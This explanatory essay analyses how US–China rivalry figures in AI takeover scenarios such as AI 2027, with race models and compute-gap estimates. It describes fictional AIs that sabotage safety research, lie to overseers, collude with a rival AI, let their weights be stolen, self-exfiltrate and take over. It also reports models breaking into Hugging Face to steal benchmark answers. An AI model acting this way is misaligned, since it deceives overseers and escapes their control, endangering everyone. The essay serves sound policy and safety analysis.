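# The US–China race in AI takeover scenarios

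## What the race does in an AI takeover story

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Researchers argued about the possibility in general terms for decades. Since 2025, forecasters have also written dated scenarios of it, with named companies, spies and cabinet meetings. In many of these, the United States and China are competing to build the most powerful AI. The competition matters most at the point where the people in charge of an AI find signs that it is working against them, but keep using it because a rival country is close behind.

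### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers meant to give it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers do not write a modern AI's goals line by line. They train a very large network of numbers on text and tasks, and afterwards they can only watch how it behaves and guess how thoroughly it learned what they meant to teach. The numbers that training produces are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so they are worth stealing.

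An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that feeds on itself because AI does the AI research. Forecasters measure it with the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a project's algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week's work brings as much algorithmic progress as human researchers alone would make in a week and a half. *AI 2027*, the best known of the takeover scenarios, uses this measure throughout. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, released it in April 2025. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for half of AI progress in *AI 2027*. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace. So when the multiplier in the story reaches 10, AI progress as a whole is only about 5 times faster than normal.

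### Why does nobody stop?

In an AI takeover story, the AI needs months or years to gather enough power, and for much of that time humans could switch it off. The story therefore needs a reason why they don't stop if they see signs of danger.

An AI takeover story has to explain why people don't stop the AI. One explanation is that a capable enough AI might hide its aims completely, leaving no warning. Others are that people are less willing to act because the evidence is unclear, the AI is making its owners rich, or those who could stop it would lose power by doing so. Rivalry differs from all of these because it can deter even people who believe the warning. A leader can think the AI is dangerous, want to stop, and still conclude that stopping alone would only hand the technology to someone less careful.

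The same reasoning applies to real companies. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Fortune (2026) reported that alarm spread inside and outside the AI companies, and experts explained that no company could credibly slow down alone because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would allow a slowdown to be verified and apply the same rules to everyone at once. A government can in principle impose such rules on companies within its borders but not on a foreign state, so a foreign rival makes a better obstacle in a story than a domestic one.

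### *AI 2027* up to the vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AIs that speed up AI research. Its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is short of good chips and trails by about six months in mid-2026. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

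OpenBrain's progress multiplier climbs from 3 in January to 10 in June and about 50 in September, when Agent-4 arrives. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, because its training rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty. It plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Humans then notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when noise is added to its internals, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also detect unexpected thoughts of deception and takeover. Safety researchers circulate a memo and ask the company to go back to Agent-3. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

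In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the outcry the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which hears both sides. Here the story splits. In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in 2030 its descendants kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers then prove that Agent-4 has been lying, the company shuts it down, and a small group of humans keeps control. (Both endings also pass through a deal between the two countries.)

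AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its five authors wrote the scenario period by period, asking each time what would happen next, then discarded the draft and started over. They wrote the race ending first and found it the most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending, from the same branching point, to show what they thought was the most likely way for humans to stay in control. They recommend neither ending as a plan. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance had reached one half, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for an AI that outdoes the best human programmers.

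That method is good at catching steps that do not follow. It is weaker evidence about the race itself, because players given a Chinese competitor will naturally compete with it. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which also reported that the same group now wants to delay superintelligence to 2040.

The race's role in the story depends heavily on the choice to have Agent-4 caught. AI 2027 considers it very plausible that nobody would have caught it at all. In that version, there would have been no memo and no vote, and the two-month gap would have explained much less of what happens.

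### Necessary cause, aggravating cause, justification

A race can contribute to a takeover in three ways, and the scenarios often mix them. It is a necessary cause if people would have heeded the warning had there been no race. It is an aggravating cause if the danger would have arisen anyway and the race leaves less time to react. It is a justification if people cite it to defend what they already wanted to do.

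A reader can tell these roles apart by removing only the rival from the story and seeing what changes. If the people who have the warning now stop, the race was necessary. If they face the same danger but have more time, it was aggravating. If they act exactly as before and only their speeches change, it was a justification. The test shows what the plot depends on, but judging whether real officials would behave like the characters requires evidence from outside the story.

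The race is a necessary cause in one of the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. An AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about $140,000 before anyone shuts it down. The incident frightens people, and the American President asks companies to pause deployments. In 2029 another developer, EthosAI, announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release, and it asks Washington and Beijing to ban all models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally. Both leaders take the danger seriously enough to restrict public releases, but they let internal development continue because neither will risk domination by the other. Without China, the American President would lose his main reason for refusing the full ban,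 and half of the council advising him already regards AI as a greater threat to the country than China. No takeover follows in either of the scenario's endings, so the race is necessary here for a continued risk and not for a catastrophe.

The theft in *AI 2027* shows how a race can aggravate the risk of a takeover. According to the AI Futures Project, it worsens the competitive pressure by reducing the American lead. Without DeepCent, Agent-4 would still be misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it, but the company could spend more than two months finding that out. The rivalry also removes some of the people who might have raised the alarm. After the theft, the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and the company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might blow the whistle.

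The use of the race as a justification is clearest in the race ending of *AI 2027*, a month after the vote. In October, the argument for keeping Agent-4 was that America might lose its lead. By November, DeepCent has slipped to three months behind, and China, now afraid of misalignment itself, offers large concessions for a joint pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods. Since a narrow lead and a wider one are both treated as reasons to continue, the size of the lead is probably not what produced the decision. The AI gains ever wider deployment by citing the race, and *AI 2027* remarks that persuading people is not very difficult, because they wanted to deploy it anyway.

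### Removing the rival from the vote

The October vote is harder to classify. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent is just as close and the evidence is just as murky, but the committee slows down because of public pressure and its own fears. AI 2027 therefore doesn't treat a close rival as sufficient to make people carry on. A close rival would still be necessary for the race ending if, without one, two of the ten members would have changed sides, since that is enough to reverse the result.

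There is a fair case that without China, two members would have voted differently in the committee's 6–4 decision to continue. OpenBrain would still have American competitors, but in July they were only approaching the level it had reached in January, and they were lobbying for rules to slow it down. The President could also legally restrain them, and in the slowdown ending he uses emergency powers to transfer their computing capacity to OpenBrain. Without DeepCent, a pause of a few months would therefore do OpenBrain little harm. But the committee would still have two motives to continue. The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, which gives any member who wants to continue a respectable justification, and the AI Futures Project notes in its summary that the company leaders and defence officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down. On balance, the race looks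 necessary to the 6–4 result, though a somewhat more ambitious committee could have reached it without a Chinese rival.

The answer also depends on when China is removed from the scenario. If it were removed in 2025 instead of on the day of the vote, OpenBrain would still race its American competitors, automate its research and train Agent-4 in much the same way. Someone would still receive the memo, though it might arrive later, and there would be fewer soldiers in the building.

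### The same race in other scenarios

Another of the five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, *Arms Race*, is entirely about the rivalry. Its first half resembles *AI 2027*. The United States and China each pool their leading companies in a secret state project, and in 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of several American models with an insider's help. By 2028 both governments have pushed safety aside as a luxury. In one ending humans fight a war, and in the other they hold back in a wary standoff between blocs. Without the rivalry, hardly any of the plot would remain, so the race is essential to this disaster. But the disaster is not an AI takeover, which would also require an AI that wants control and is able to get it.

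The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the misaligned Agent-4 but adds two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that trail OpenBrain by only a month. DeepCent starts more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2. When the memo leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other under government supervision. The results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. They know that shutting it down may lose the race to China, but they reason that if America wins with a misaligned AI, the AI will be the actual winner, so the President has it shut down.

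Unlike the committee in *AI 2027*, this White House has a second strong model to fall back on, and the scenario explicitly assumes a somewhat more competent government. The White House's decision is therefore not evidence of what a real administration would do, but it does confirm that the forecasters who popularized the race argument do not think that argument has to win.

China still affects the story in another way. Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's security and expects that the company may shut it down, so it lets the next Chinese theft succeed. A copy reaches DeepCent, wins over the Chinese model there, and later escapes to computers around the world. Without a Chinese rival, Agent-4 can still try to smuggle out its own weights, but it had kept that plan as a last resort because it would have little computing power, no alibi and no powerful ally.

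## Narrow leads and the cost of pausing

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers ask the company to stop using Agent-4 until they understand it better. The company carries on, and in the race ending the Oversight Committee backs it a month later. The argument that defeats the researchers has four premises:

1. The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive.
2. DeepCent is only two months behind.
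3. A pause would give up the lead.
4. Whoever holds the lead will control the future.

An official could accept all four premises and still vote to pause, because the argument leaves out how likely a takeover is and how much worse it would be than coming second. The premises are also less certain than they sound in committee.

### Inconclusive evidence

The evidence in the story is inconclusive. OpenBrain's researchers have built deliberately misaligned models and shown that the company's methods could not reliably detect or remove scheming, but this doesn't prove that Agent-4 is scheming. The probes that pick up thoughts of deception also give false alarms. Less worried colleagues add that Agent-3 is watching Agent-4 inside a secure data center, so even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm.

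A lack of proof favors continuing only if the people who want to stop have to prove their case. OpenBrain decided in April to put the burden of proof on them. With most dangerous machines, the people who want to keep using them have to show that the machines are safe. An airline with inconclusive evidence of a cracked wing, for example, grounds the plane.

A pause can also produce better evidence. In the slowdown ending, the committee leaves Agent-4 running at first but cuts the shared memory through which its half a million copies communicate. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated older copies about their past work. The copies contradict one another, which exposes the lie. So the evidence was weak in September partly because nobody had yet run these tests. However, the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario so that the investigation succeeds. A more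 careful Agent-4 might have given consistent answers, leaving the committee as unsure as before and OpenBrain with a smaller lead over DeepCent.

### How far behind is the rival?

A lead is the time the second-placed project needs to reach the leader's present level. The officials in *AI 2027* measure it slightly differently, by how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level. In August 2027, DeepCent's progress multiplier is 10. OpenBrain's was 10 in June, so DeepCent is two months behind.

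The two measures agree only if the rival moves as fast as the leader did. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over those two months. If it averaged about 17.5, OpenBrain made 35 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. DeepCent would need three and a half months to make the same progress if its multiplier stayed at 10, and two months if it rose as quickly as OpenBrain's. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power, so the time it needs is probably between those two figures.

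Real Chinese developers are further behind than that. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the general reaction. A week later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had an overall hacking score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. CAISI cautioned that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability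 had a wide margin of error because it was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI hacking ability for longer, comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. In July 2026 it estimated that the open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a Chinese model released in October performed about as well as an American one from June, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

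Other measures of the gap conflict. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reported that the gap on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis had grown from 4 points in January to 18 by December. Part of that growth came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks for AI agents. American companies had also released several stronger models in quick succession.

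AISI's steady gap in months and the index's widening gap in points may both be right. If the leaders speed up, a rival that stays four months behind falls further behind in ability, because each of those months contains more progress.

Every estimate given in months puts the US lead at more than two months. These estimates don't contradict *AI 2027*, which has DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, close to what testers measured. The gap later shrinks to two months largely because China steals Agent-2. Without a theft, American leaders facing the same decision would probably have a lead of four to eight months.

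A large weakness of that estimate is that testers mostly compare released models, whereas OpenBrain does not release its best ones. If American companies hold back more than Chinese companies do, the true lead is longer than estimated. The officials deciding on a pause might not know how long it is.

### What a month costs

If OpenBrain halted all its research for one month in August 2027, DeepCent, with a multiplier of 10, would make ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress. OpenBrain starts about 35 months ahead on the same scale, so it would still be about 25 months ahead when it resumed. Even if DeepCent's multiplier climbed as fast as OpenBrain's had, OpenBrain would lose only about half of its lead. The third premise therefore holds only for a long pause.

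The loss would also be less than ten months, because the progress multiplier leaves out computing power. DeepCent's overall progress would be about five months' worth.

Catching up may also be easier than overtaking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Michael Kratsios, the US science advisor, accused Moonshot of having "distilled" Anthropic's work, or trained a model on the outputs of Anthropic's models. If Chinese developers rely on American models in this way, an American pause would leave them with less to learn from, so they could catch up and then slow down. This effect would be weaker in *AI 2027*, where DeepCent has its own automated researchers by August.

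During an intelligence explosion, a leader can lose more ground with each month it pauses. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress reaches 50 times the ordinary rate in September, so one month is worth more than four years of ordinary progress. A rival with a similar multiplier would gain that much in each month OpenBrain paused. A leader loses the least ground by pausing early, when there is the least evidence that a pause is needed. The clearest warning signs in the scenario arrive with Agent-4, when a pause would already give up much more ground.

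### Computing power and the way back

In the slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain loses its lead when it replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in English its overseers can read. Its multiplier falls from 70 to 20, but OpenBrain recovers within months.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Share of the world's AI computing power | Position |
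|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | OpenBrain 20%, DeepCent 10% | OpenBrain two months ahead |
| October 2027 | 70 with Agent-4, 20 with Safer-1 | Not stated | OpenBrain 20%, DeepCent 10% | OpenBrain's lead is shrinking |
| December 2027 | Not stated | Not stated | OpenBrain 50%, DeepCent 10% | Roughly level |
| February 2028 | 200 | 150 | OpenBrain 50%, DeepCent 10% | OpenBrain slightly ahead |

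The recovery comes mainly from an emergency merger of American companies' computing power, which gives OpenBrain five times as much as DeepCent. By then AIs do all the AI research in both countries, so both sides are short of chips for experiments rather than researchers. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, but they make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster because they spend so much time waiting for computing power. A small, brilliant team could once make up for a shortage of chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, but that advantage disappears when both sides have automated their research.

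On this account, a project's share of computing power can matter more than a lead in models, because a pause can use up that lead. Computing power affects how fast the project moves when it resumes.

The story doesn't prove that computing power alone would be enough. American cyberattacks also slow China's progress by 40% in February 2028. By then, OpenBrain's researchers have solved in about three months an alignment problem that might have taken them years. And although OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power, its multiplier is only a third higher.

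Still, the case against pausing leaves out the merger. Opponents tell the committee that a slowdown would sacrifice the lead unless America sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and that both are unlikely. But the merger is a realistic way to pause and stay ahead, and the White House already drew up a plan for it in August.

The real gap in computing power between the US and China is wide in late 2026. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Horinger, a site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centers. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval: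 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap is unlikely to close soon. The central projection in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* is 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, far below what Colossus 2 has now. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

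These figures describe one site and one chipmaker, and Chinese developers also use foreign chips. American policy could quickly change how much computing power China has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

If computing power matters as much as *AI 2027* implies, the United States could pause for longer than the committee believes without losing its lead. In reality, though, Chinese developers have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average despite having far fewer chips, so the shortage hasn't slowed them in proportion. The AI Futures Project expects chips to become decisive only once AIs do nearly all the research, and nobody has been able to test that yet.

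### What the lead is worth

The last premise depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A two-month lead would not normally provide one, but with a multiplier of 50, two months bring 100 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or more than eight years. By August, officials in the story are asking whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenseless against cyberattacks.

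Scholars disagree about whether such an advantage is possible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the main fear that advanced AI could cancel a country's nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defense that nothing gets through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other scholars expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. New weapons also take time to procure and produce, however clever the designer is.

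Even a lead that isn't decisive can be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike, justified or not, might make states quick to attack in a crisis. In the slowdown ending, China considers war for a related reason: it expects America to build a lead that China can never overcome.

The events of *AI 2027* don't support the premise in the form the committee hears it. In December 2027 the two countries are level and deadlocked in cyberwarfare, and nobody conquers anybody. Losing the lead for a couple of months does not settle the future. For that, China would have to get far enough ahead to dominate America, stay there long enough to do it, and want to. (Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.)

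A lead may also shrink without a pause. The AI Futures Project notes that faster research reaches diminishing returns sooner. If human researchers would reach the limits of a technology in five or ten years, AIs that made research 100 times faster would reach them in a few weeks. The leader would then slow down while the rival caught up, until someone found a new approach. A two-month lead that mattered a great deal just after a breakthrough could therefore mean almost nothing once both sides had absorbed it.

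The premise also takes for granted that the leading country controls its own AI, which is exactly what the safety team doubts.

### Weighing the two risks

A simple calculation shows what the committee would need to believe. Let *p* be the chance that its own AI is misaligned and will take over if work continues, and *T* the loss from a takeover. The expected loss from proceeding is then *pT*.

Pausing has two possible results. With probability 1 − *q* the leader keeps its lead, and the pause removes a share *r* of the risk from its own AI. With probability *q* the lead passes to the rival. The rival's AI may then take over, with probability *s*, or the rival may stay in control and dominate everyone else, at a loss of *C*. The expected loss from pausing is:

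(1 − *q*) × *p*(1 − *r*)*T* + *q* × (*sT* + (1 − *s*)*C*)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the US and Chinese AIs each have a 30% chance of being misaligned, and that a US pause would halve the risk from the US AI but have a 50% chance of giving China the lead. Suppose also that an AI takeover counts as a loss of 100 and Chinese dominance as a loss of 50. Proceeding then has an expected loss of 30. Pausing has an expected loss of 40, with 7.5 from the cases where the US keeps its lead and 32.5 from the cases where it doesn't, so proceeding is better. If the chance of losing the lead is only 20%, the expected loss from pausing falls to 25, and pausing is better.

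With these assumptions the two choices are equally bad when the chance of losing the lead is 30%. The break-even point moves a long way when the other beliefs change:

| Invented assumptions | Pause if the chance of losing the lead is below |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% |
| Chinese dominance is as bad as a takeover | 18% |
| A pause removes all the risk from one's own AI | 46% |
| Both AIs have a 60% chance of being misaligned | 60% |
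| One's own AI has a 60% chance, the rival's 30% | 86% |

So even someone who considers Chinese dominance as bad as an AI takeover should sometimes pause. Evidence specific to one's own AI has the largest effect in the table, and the memo about Agent-4 is such evidence. If the memo led the committee to put the chance that Agent-4 was misaligned at 60%, while leaving its estimate for DeepCent's AI at 30%, proceeding would make sense only if the committee were almost certain that pausing would lose the lead.

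The formula favors proceeding in some respects. It assumes that a leader who carries on is sure to stay ahead and faces no danger from the rival's AI. It also treats a lost lead as lost for good, although OpenBrain regains its lead. In another respect it favors pausing, because it leaves out the danger that the leader's own AI still poses after the leader falls behind. It also omits the possibility that a pause might prevent or provoke a war. Finally, it treats the chance of losing the lead as fixed, but that chance depends on the length of the pause, so the committee could choose a short one and reconsider after a month.

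### A model of the race

The calculation treats the rival's behavior as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and respond to one another. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will avoid disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

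A team that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If another team wins safely, the payoff depends on enmity, a number *e* between 0 and 1. At zero enmity a team is just as happy for a rival to win. At full enmity it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. (In the invented numbers above, Chinese dominance is half as bad as a takeover, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.5.)

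The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. When every team knows every other team's skill, the result depends on the two most skilled teams. Suppose the leader is ahead in skill by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. This is worth doing if *s* − *d* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, the second team's payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *d*/*e* before the second team gains by overtaking.

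The safety of the winning AI is thus proportional to the lead. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4. In this model, a narrow lead produces a dangerous AI even though every team fully understands the danger.

Extra teams can increase the danger because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that information about teams' skill increases the danger. With full enmity and skill spread evenly between 0 and 1, two teams that know nobody's skill, including their own, each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both skills, it rises to 67% on average. With three teams, the chance is 67% without this information and 75% with it. Information increases the danger because a team that knows its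 rival is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race, while a team that doesn't know the standings gains only a slightly better chance of winning from such a cut.

Both teams are worse off for compromising on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. Two fully informed teams with full enmity can expect one sixth each. They could expect one half each if both made their AIs completely safe, but neither team can bring that about alone.

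The vote in *AI 2027* resembles the full-information case in the 2013 model, since both governments know that the gap is about two months. But the teams in that model choose once and cannot react to each other, while a committee can watch its rival and change course.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms can react to each other. The firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Information therefore helps in this model, whereas it did harm in the earlier one, probably because a firm can make its restraint depend on its rival's only if it can see what the rival is doing. This model is the better guide for two governments that deal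 with each other repeatedly, and it implies that OpenBrain's secrecy about its models is itself a danger.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the share of the danger that falls on others, and competition with rivals. Removing China from the race would weaken only the third.

### What players do

People do not always behave as the models predict, and governments have never faced this decision, so researchers have used games to study it. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams run governments and AI companies. The facilitators described AI races as destabilizing. Players also repeatedly reached international agreements, though these often proved fragile.

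War games like these are useful for finding moves that an author would miss, but they are a poor way to estimate how often a real government would pause. The designers decide how likely a disaster is and how clearly the players can see it coming, and the players face no real consequences for their choices. The roughly 25 exercises behind *AI 2027* have the same limits.

Laboratory experiments offer more control in a much simpler setting. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game that Domingos and Han designed for two players, each running a company. In every round, a player chooses either safe development, which costs money and brings one step of progress, or unsafe development, which brings one and a half steps but raises the player's own risk of a setback. From the fifth round onward, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who has made the most progress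 wins the prize. A player one step behind can catch up in two rounds by developing unsafely while the other develops safely.

In an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people's choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent had done. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development to catch up. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not significantly predict their choices after accounting for position and history. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that leading language models played more extreme strategies than people did, which is a reason not to treat a war game played by AIs as a forecast of human behavior.

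The setback in this game hits only the player who took the risk, whereas a takeover would hit everyone, so the experiment can't show how often officials would gamble. It does suggest that the side to worry about is the one that is behind, because it will cut corners to catch up. The committee in *AI 2027* fears what would happen if America fell behind, but it argues mostly about what China would do with the lead. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent is the one that cuts corners. In January 2028 it suspects that its own AI is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further back. It settles for a quick alignment method that is meant to preserve performance, but the method fails.

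## Stolen models and espionage

A country that has fallen behind can also catch up by stealing a model. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has too few chips to close a six-month gap through research alone, so Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights. The planners expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Instead of taking Agent-1 right away, they wait for a better model, even though it may be harder to reach, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

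### What the theft changes in *AI 2027*

Shortly before the theft, the President in the AI Futures Project's story considers nationalizing OpenBrain but only adds security requirements to its military contract. After the theft, soldiers and intelligence officers join the company's security team. American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little harm because China has already cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan, and the gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent, largely a commercial matter until February, becomes a military one.

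The theft also makes secrecy look prudent, since there really are spies inside OpenBrain. Efforts to stop further leaks include clearance rules in May, under which some safety sympathizers lose their jobs, and the wiretapping of employees in August, which catches the last Chinese spy.

By September, OpenBrain has put Agent-4, a misaligned AI, in charge of its cybersecurity, including the security of the computers Agent-4 runs on. The company chose Agent-4 because it is a superhuman hacker and the danger of Chinese infiltration is extreme.

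The theft of Agent-2 probably only hastens the military's involvement. By August the White House is alarmed mainly by the speed of AI research, which would have drawn in the military even without the theft.

### An AI that lets itself be stolen

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project adds a second theft, which Agent-4 lets succeed. Nobody at OpenBrain notices it, and the hackers don't know that Agent-4 helped them.

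At DeepCent, the copy meets Deep-1, which the company built from the stolen Agent-2. Deep-1 already does most of the company's work and is also misaligned. The two AIs agree to cooperate, and within weeks Deep-1 is nearly as capable as Agent-4. When the President shuts Agent-4 down in late October, the United States falls behind China for the first time, and the US government doesn't know why. In November, Agent-4 publishes its own weights, and more than a dozen governments start using it.

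American officials heed the warning and shut down their best model, but the second theft undoes the shutdown because a copy is already abroad. The theft is also risky for the thief, because stolen weights come with whatever goals the training produced. DeepCent's staff are wary of an American trick, but they leave Deep-1 to examine Agent-4.

This scenario needs more luck than the original *AI 2027*, because Agent-4 must control security, a rival must attempt a theft in the right few weeks, and the rival's AI must choose an alliance over reporting what it has found. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented that he hadn't carefully considered such an alliance before. He also conceded that it is a flaw in the original that Agent-4 accepts being shut down without resisting.

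### Weights, ideas, outputs and open models

People use "stealing AI" for several different things, and one of the four in this table isn't stealing at all.

| Transfer | What the follower gets | What it still needs | How long the benefit lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A finished model that it can run and modify | Chips | Until newer models leave the copy behind |
| Leaked research ideas | A better way to build models | Chips, data and engineers | Until a better method appears, or the follower would have found this one anyway |
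| Distillation | Training data produced by a stronger model | Its own model and the rest of the training | As long as it can keep using newer models |
| Openly published weights | The same as stolen weights, but legally | Chips | Until newer models leave it behind, though every other follower has it too |

Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, called the models themselves AI companies' crown jewels in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Whoever steals a model's weights gets its abilities without the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

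Research ideas leak much more easily than model weights. Many fit into a sentence or two, and employees who change jobs take them to other companies. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Ideas may also be worth more than weights in the long run, because Agent-2 is out of date within months, whereas a better training method improves every model that the follower trains afterwards.

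Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but it cannot capture a whole model, as Toner told the senators. White House science advisor Michael Kratsios also wrote that the copies don't reach the full abilities of the originals but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Unlike the rest, open publication lets the developer decide what to release and when. The developer can hold back a model it considers dangerous, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

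### What a stolen model is worth without chips

If AI did not speed up AI research, a developer that stole the leading model would gain roughly as much time as it was behind. A developer seven months behind would have built an equally good model in seven months anyway.

In an intelligence explosion, a stolen model can also speed up the thief's own AI research. When China steals Agent-2 in AI 2027, the model is tripling OpenBrain's rate of algorithmic progress, while the latest Agent-1 could only double it. A rival with OpenBrain's chips and its own model as good as Agent-1 would make 12 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in six months. With Agent-2, it would make 18 months of progress in the same time.

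DeepCent briefly matches OpenBrain's best model after stealing it in February. By August, DeepCent is two months behind again and progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, even though its spies have also brought it research ideas. The AI Futures Project attributes the slower pace mainly to DeepCent's shortage of computing power, and the gap is more likely to grow than shrink.

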